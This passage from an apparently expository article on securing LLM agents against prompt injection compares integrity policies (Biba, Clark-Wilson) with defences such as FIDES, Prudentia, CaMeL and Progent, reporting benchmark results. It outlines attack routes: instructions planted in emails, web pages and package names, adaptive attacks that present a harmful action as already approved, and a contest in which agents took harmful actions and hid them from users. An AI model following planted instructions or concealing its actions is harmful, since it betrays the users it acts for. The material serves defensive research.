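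They don't offer a similar blanket permission for secrets, because whether it is appropriate to release private data depends on the situation. Whether it is appropriate to endorse untrusted data may also depend on the situation. A list of chores may be safe to endorse for an agent that can only edit a calendar, but not for one that can make payments. For a single consequential action, approving the action is better than endorsing the data, because it takes no more of the user's time and covers only that action.

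### Clark and Wilson's certified procedures

Endorsement has a precedent in business computing. In 1987, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney published *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, which argued that companies care more about preventing fraud and error than about secrecy. It prompted the workshop whose papers Katzke and Ruthberg published.

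Clark and Wilson divided data into *constrained data items*, such as a company's accounts, and *unconstrained data items*, such as what a clerk types. Only certified programs, called *transformation procedures*, may change constrained data. If a procedure accepts unconstrained data, someone must certify that, for every possible input, it makes only valid changes or none at all. The procedure either turns the input into a constrained item or rejects it. A typical example is a data-entry program that checks whether an account exists and an amount is within a limit.

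Strict integrity allows such a step only by exemption, but Clark and Wilson made it a normal part of their model and stated what a program must do to qualify. They also barred anyone who certifies a procedure from running it. William Shockley tried to implement their rules with Biba's labels in his design for business systems, which has many exempt subjects.

A certifier judges a program once for all inputs, whereas Prudentia's user judges one text at a time. Certification is stronger where possible, since the program applies the same checks to the thousandth input as to the first. But as with the proven parsers, someone must first define exactly which inputs are valid, and nobody can do that for a to-do list written in prose.

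### Who may endorse

A demoted agent cannot endorse its own input, because the text it is judging may have determined its judgement. If the agent could raise the email's label, an attacker could defeat the low label by adding a sentence that persuades the agent to raise it. In Garby and colleagues' language, a demoted conversation may run the endorsement operation, but the result still carries the conversation's low label.

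Asking a second model to judge the text has the same weakness as the support agent's credential check, since the text can contain arguments for trusting it. In *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) describe a user who wants a Python package that prints coloured text. The agent finds the name termcolor in a forum post. An attacker could instead post a package whose name includes the words "this is the right package".

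They therefore require that the candidate value must not influence the standard it is checked against. A component with no access to the candidate works out the expected value, using only trusted sources such as the user's request, the user's address book or the planner's own knowledge. Ordinary code then compares the two, and the agent may use the candidate only if they match. An attacker can make this check fail but cannot get a value of their choice through it.

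In one test by Seip and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 sent a sales report to someone whose email address resembled a coworker's. An address book would have helped. But the guarantee depends on the reference sources, and they treat GitHub as an authority for some values, although they acknowledge that outsiders can post there.

Louck requires at least two independent trusted sources to support the value. Suppose the supplier's page gives a new bank account. The agent may pay into it if the company's supplier register and the bank both confirm the account, but ten web pages that repeat the number do not count. An attacker who controls one trusted source therefore still cannot authorise a payment. This works only if the sources are independent, and they would not be if the register and the bank had both relied on the same email.

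If two such sources are not available, Louck requires the user to authorise the specific action. The authorisation works once, for one tool, one payee and one amount, so an attacker cannot change the payee after the user has agreed. SAFE-Mem also relies on the user, but Li, Kang and colleagues warn that an assistant might persuade a user to remember a web page's recommendation, which would give the recommendation the user's authority.

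These checks work for values that someone can confirm elsewhere, such as an account number or a package name. Seip and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails when a user asks for a laptop with a certain feature and only the seller's page gives that information. The to-do email has the same problem, since no register or address book contains the ten items its sender had in mind. The user must either endorse the list or approve what the agent does with it.

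## How many attacks succeed, and how much work gets done, under each policy?

In the closest thing to a direct test of Biba's three policies on agents, an agent that followed the ring policy carried out 152 injected tasks, while agents that followed low-water-mark and strict integrity carried out none. But when there was no attack, the low-water-mark agent completed only 41.9% of its users' tasks on average and the strict integrity agent 46.5%, compared with 84.3% for the ring agent. Later models and planners have closed much of this gap.

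### Three planners on AgentDojo

These figures come from Costa and colleagues, who tested FIDES and several simpler planners on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office, a travel service, a bank and a Slack workspace. They used 97 user tasks and 36 injection tasks (things an attacker wants the agent to do). To measure security, they paired every user task with every injection task in the same environment. They assumed the attacker knew the agent's tools, so the planted instructions named them. The model was GPT-4o, and the results are averages over five runs.

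Three of the planners behave much as Biba's policies would require:

- The basic planner without policy checks reads everything and keeps all its permissions, as under the ring policy.
- The basic planner with checks becomes untrusted when it reads untrusted data and then loses its consequential actions, as under low-water-mark.
- The Variable Passing planner never reads untrusted data. It stores such data in variables that it can only pass on, so it stays trusted, as under strict integrity.

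This parallel is an interpretation. Costa and colleagues never mention Biba. Narisetty and colleagues connect such defences with his model but don't match individual planners to his policies.

The planners also differ from Biba's policies in two ways. After a demotion, the basic planner may still send an email or create a calendar entry if everyone who receives the data is allowed to read it. The rule for payments ignores the labels of a call's arguments, so the Variable Passing planner can use an account number from a stranger's email, which strict integrity would forbid.

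| | Basic, no checks (ring) | Basic, with checks (low-water-mark) | Variable Passing (strict integrity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful injections | 152 | 0 | 0 |
| Office tasks completed | 75.0% | 37.0% | 47.5% |
| Travel tasks completed | 70.0% | 73.0% | 43.0% |
| Banking tasks completed | 98.8% | 37.5% | 57.4% |
| Slack tasks completed | 93.3% | 20.0% | 38.1% |

The injection counts are out of several hundred pairings, and the completion rates are for runs without attacks. The last column is for Variable Passing without policy checks. Adding those checks changes little, because this planner reads nothing that would lower its integrity level.

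### What the zeros leave out

AgentDojo's own scoring found 20 successful attacks on the basic planner with checks and 12 on Variable Passing. Costa and colleagues inspected these cases by hand and rejected all of them, along with 8 of the 160 that AgentDojo had counted against the planner without checks. The rejected cases were mostly of three kinds:

- AgentDojo counted a tool call as a success even though the monitor had blocked it.
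- The policy permitted the action, such as adding a calendar event with no other participants.
- The attack changed only the agent's words, for instance by making it tell the user to visit a particular place because it was "incredibly gorgeous".

Only the blocked calls are clear scoring errors. In the other cases, the attacker got what the injection asked for, and the policy had no rule against it. The zeros therefore mean only that no attack broke the policy's rules. A planted travel recommendation does the same kind of harm as the page where the supplier praised its own reliability.

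The labels also favoured the defences. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it. For example, if one attack was in an email body, all email bodies were marked untrusted. This gives a clean test of the rules, but it excludes attacks through data that nobody thought to label, like those that succeeded when Nikolić and colleagues left part of a page unmasked.

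### Why travel is different

With the checks on, the basic planner completed about half as many office tasks and lost an even larger share of its banking and Slack tasks. It completed no fewer travel tasks, and the rise from 70% to 73% is within the variation between runs. Many travel tasks need only tools that a demoted agent may still use, and none of them required sending data to someone who was not allowed to see it. In Biba's terms, the agent read low and then wrote low, so the demotion did not block the writes it still had to make.

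With Variable Passing, the planner completed 43% of AgentDojo's travel tasks, although Costa and colleagues found none that an agent could complete just by passing variables along. They classified every AgentDojo task by what the planner needs to know. In 90% of the travel tasks, a model has to read something, such as hotel reviews, even if the planner does not.

It did so partly by guessing. In some tasks it recommended the right hotel without having seen any ratings. In a banking task, the user asked the price of a New Year's gift. The planner could not read what each transaction was for, but it found only one dated 1 January and gave that amount. Other tasks count as complete if the agent does nothing, which is easy for a planner that cannot read the data. Variables alone are enough for 18.7% of the banking tasks, but the planner completed 57.4%.

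### A stronger model and the full FIDES

Costa and colleagues repeated the tests with o1, an early *reasoning model*, which works through a problem at length before it answers. The table gives the average completion rate over the four environments.

| Planner | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 84.3% | 84.0% |
| Basic, with checks | 41.9% | 44.4% |
| Variable Passing | 46.5% | 18.1% |
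| FIDES, with checks | 50.0% | 60.8% |

With o1, Variable Passing completed only 2% of travel tasks, and strict integrity fell from slightly ahead of low-water-mark to far behind it. The planner's instructions were to stop if it needed to see hidden data, and o1 may have obeyed them more often. The paper's tables don't support its description of Variable Passing with o1 as performing well. On this evidence, an agent that can never read untrusted text usually gets little done.

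FIDES does better because it can also have a quarantined model read the hidden text, or read the text directly and be demoted. With checks on, no injections succeeded. With GPT-4o, it completed 59.0% of office tasks, 41.0% of travel tasks, 52.5% of banking tasks and 47.6% of Slack tasks. These rates are higher than those of the basic planner with checks on, except in travel, where GPT-4o often used the variables badly. With o1, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks.

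Hiding text is not enough without the checks. When Costa and colleagues switched the checks off, 21 injections succeeded against FIDES, because the planner could open a variable and follow the instructions inside it. That is no better than the 20 that succeeded against Tool Filter, a simpler defence in which a model discards any tools the task doesn't seem to need before the agent starts.

Many of FIDES's failures happen because the policy works as intended. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, but the policy doesn't let the agent schedule a payment after reading the file. Other failures were the model's mistakes. In one Slack task, the user named the channel, but the planner unnecessarily listed all the channels and lost its trusted status. The tested version also left out the restricted answers, such as a yes or no, that FIDES can request from its quarantined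 model. These results therefore don't show how much more work the agent could do with such answers or what attacks they would let in.

Planted text can also distract an agent that doesn't obey it. Without checks, attacks lowered the basic planner's average completion rate with GPT-4o from 84.3% to 72.0%. With checks, they lowered its rate on Slack tasks from 20.0% to 9.5%. FIDES with checks stayed at about 50%, presumably because the planted text seldom reached its planner.

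Narisetty and colleagues cite a better result for CaMeL, a related design in which the plan cannot depend on anything the tools return. With o3, a later reasoning model, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as much text. The set-ups differ, so this doesn't show that CaMeL is better than FIDES, but it suggests that a planner can stay close to strict integrity and still complete most tasks.

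### How often the agent has to ask

Kolluri and colleagues object to comparing defended agents with an undefended one that never asks for approval, because real products, such as GitHub Copilot, ask the user to approve consequential actions. An agent that asks before every payment may complete many tasks, but the user has to be there to approve each one. Kolluri and colleagues therefore measured how much each agent can do on its own.

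Suppose an agent attempts n tasks. Let τᵢ be the sequence of tool calls it makes on task i, and let v(τᵢ) be the number of those calls that need a person's approval. The *human-in-the-loop load* is the total number of approvals on the tasks that the agent completes:

load = Σ v(τᵢ), over completed tasks only

The *task completion rate at k*, or TCR@k, is the share of tasks that the agent completes with at most k approvals:

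TCR@k = (1/n) × (number of completed tasks i with v(τᵢ) ≤ k)

TCR@0 is therefore the share that the agent completes without interrupting anyone, and TCR@∞ is the ordinary completion rate.

The AgentDojo comparison covers four agents. Basic asks the user before every consequential action. Basic-IFC, named after information-flow control, asks only when a call would break the policy, so it is a low-water-mark agent whose user can grant exceptions. FIDES does the same but hides untrusted text from its planner. Prudentia gets the policy in advance, plans around it and can ask the user to endorse data. The table gives the results with GPT-5, the newest model tested.

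| Agent | TCR@∞ | Load | TCR@0 | TCR@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 72.3% | 52.0 | 35.1% | 63.2% |
| Basic-IFC | 72.3% | 40.4 | 43.4% | 66.2% |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 41.3 | 57.1% | 72.7% |
| Prudentia | 80.0% | 7.3 | 72.7% | 79.5% |

Basic and Basic-IFC complete the same tasks, so the difference in how many questions they ask comes from the labels alone. The labels, which track what the agent has read, remove about a fifth of the questions, although the number of questions varied a lot between runs. Prudentia removes most of the rest. On AgentDojo's 97 tasks, Basic asks about three questions for every four tasks it completes, while Prudentia asks about one for every eleven. Prudentia also completes more tasks without help than Basic does with unlimited approvals.

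The gain depends on the model. With the smaller reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini, Prudentia completed about 59% of tasks alone, compared with 50% and 53% for FIDES. With GPT-4o, FIDES completed more, 50.3% to Prudentia's 42.5%. Telling a model the rules probably helps only if the model can plan well enough to use them.

The load leaves out failed tasks, so an agent can lower it by failing more often. TCR@0 can't be improved this way. FIDES had a load of 7.8 with GPT-4o, but it completed only 56.3% of its tasks even with unlimited approvals.

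Prudentia's planning also costs money. With GPT-4o, an average banking task cost about 0.4 cents under Basic-IFC, 1.5 cents under FIDES and 3.9 cents under Prudentia. Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce these costs. The amounts are small compared with the value of the time a person takes to answer a question, but would matter to a company running millions of tasks.

### The same agents in a browser

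Kolluri and colleagues also tested Basic and Prudentia on 84 cases from WASP, which uses copies of GitLab and Reddit. The user asks the agent to comment on a post or upvote it, and the attacker has planted instructions, or a link containing them, in the site's text. They counted an attack as successful if it diverted the agent from the user's task, even if it did not achieve the attacker's goal. The ranges cover GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini and o4-mini.

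| | Basic | Prudentia |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, GitLab | 14.6–29.2% | 0% |
| Successful attacks, Reddit | 36.1–61.1% | 0% |
| Tasks completed, GitLab | 62.5–72.9% | 72.9–85.4% |
| Tasks completed, Reddit | 25.0–47.2% | 50.0–63.9% |
| Average approvals | 1.0–3.7 | 0 |

Here the protected agent was safer and at least as useful with every model, because the planted text often confused Basic. But these tasks suit Prudentia very well, because the agent can upvote a post or add a given comment without reading what strangers wrote, so it can finish the job and stay trusted.

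Kolluri and colleagues left FIDES out of this test because they expected it to perform much like Prudentia. They left Basic-IFC out because they expected it to perform like Basic, since nearly every page contains strangers' text and Basic-IFC treats even a click as consequential. A pure low-water-mark agent would lose its right to click as soon as the first page loaded.

### Can a model handle any input?

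The ring policy has no such drawbacks, but it requires a subject that produces good data from any input. For an agent, that means a model that never follows a planted instruction. GPT-4o plainly did not meet this requirement, but it is an old model.

Newer models do much better. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). The indirect figure matters more for an agent that reads the web, and it means about 3% of indirect attacks got through. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) described the same gap in an earlier model, which rarely failed against attacks in the chat but failed more often against those that came through tools and outside content.

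Cross doesn't say how many attempts attackers had for either score, and the number of attempts can greatly change the success rate. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. A single strong attack on this 2025 model succeeded 4.7% of the time, but the success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. Some rival models had rates as high as 92%.

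If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.047, the formula gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The measured rates are lower, most likely because some situations are much harder to attack than others and a second attempt often fails for the same reason as the first. With GPT-6 Sol's 2.9%, the formula gives 25% for ten attempts and 95% for a hundred. The true rates may be well below these, but a single score isn't enough to calculate them.

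Anthropic publishes results for several different numbers of attack attempts. VentureBeat reported the results from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, and Digital Applied (2026) reported those for Claude Fable 5, which came out in June.

| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attack success | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | coding | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
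| Claude Opus 4.6 | graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Fable 5 | coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |

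The coding tests for Opus 4.6 and for the later models may not be comparable, so the table doesn't show that Opus 4.8 was worse than its predecessor. The difference between settings is clearer, since the same model resisted every attack in a narrow coding environment but gave way in most cases when it worked through a graphical interface and the attacker could keep trying. An agent that browses the web is probably closer to the second setting.

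Progress is uneven too. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with looser safeguards, had the best result yet on an outside injection benchmark by Gray Swan. But it scored between two earlier models on coding and computer-use safety tests. Anthropic has since replaced Mythos 5, and by November Mowshowitz (2026) was reviewing Mythos 5.2 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

Other companies publish less. In a comparison of documents from mid-2026, VentureBeat found a single score from OpenAI for GPT-5.5, based on known attacks, and no injection results from Google for its Gemini 3 models. PromptArmor, a security company, reports that attacks in *FrontierBreach*, its benchmark of attacks on long business tasks, succeeded against leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon. The company has an interest in finding models vulnerable. It also describes its benchmark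 as the only known one to succeed against Gemini 4 Carbon, which suggests that the model resists attacks fairly well.

The largest body of evidence comes from a three-week public contest run by Gray Swan, with $40,000 in prizes, in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. They succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3% of the time. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and also hid it from the user, so the share of attempts that led to the harmful action was presumably higher.

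None of these models meets the ring policy's requirement. Even if a model fails only 0.4% of the time, an attacker who can publish another page for almost nothing will keep trying until one works. A failure rate of 0.4%, or even 3%, would be excellent for a spam filter, where the next message is no worse than the last.

### Attacks that adapt to the defence

The zeros for the enforced policies may overstate how secure they are. Narisetty and colleagues point out that researchers have tested these defences almost entirely against fixed sets of attacks that weren't designed to defeat them. The twelve defences that adaptive attackers later broke had also looked strong against fixed attacks.

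The objection has less force against a fixed rule than against a detector. Once an agent's context is untrusted, the monitor in FIDES blocks a payment however the attacker words the request, even if the wording fools the model. A thousand more attacks of the kind in AgentDojo would therefore still produce zero successes, and that result mostly confirms that the software applies the rule correctly. For these planners, the benchmark mainly measures how much work they can still do.

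The fixed attacks did not test what an attacker who knew the policy would do. Such an attacker would look for data wrongly labelled as trusted, or a harmful tool on the list of harmless ones, rather than spend time on wording. They might also write a false account number into an invoice that the planner was going to pay anyway, or wear down the person who approves actions.

The objection is stronger where a model helps to write the rules, as in Progent, whose policy model can also widen the list of permitted actions while the agent works. Narisetty and colleagues tried to exploit this with an adaptive attack that presented the harmful action as a routine step someone had already approved. They tested Progent on AgentDojo with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as both the agent and the policy writer. The test used eight user tasks from each of three environments, and they repeated everything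 three times.

| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Successful attacks, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Successful attacks, office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Successful attacks, average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User tasks completed, average | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did no better than the standard one on average, and Progent's own developers had found similarly low success rates with a stronger model. But these results only weakly answer the objection. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the milder wording made the agent less likely to obey, in which case the low rate reflects a weak attack as much as a good defence. The office results don't help answer the objection, because the small model ignored the planted text there even without Progent. Narisetty and colleagues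 also tried only one style of attack, and didn't test attacks that use only actions the policy already allows. With Progent, the agent completed far fewer tasks and needed about 15 times as many model calls.

Fei and colleagues attacked Progent through the summary of a long conversation, which shows what a better-informed attacker might do. The agent's software had already labelled the attacker's text as the user's request, so the attacker did not have to manipulate the policy model.
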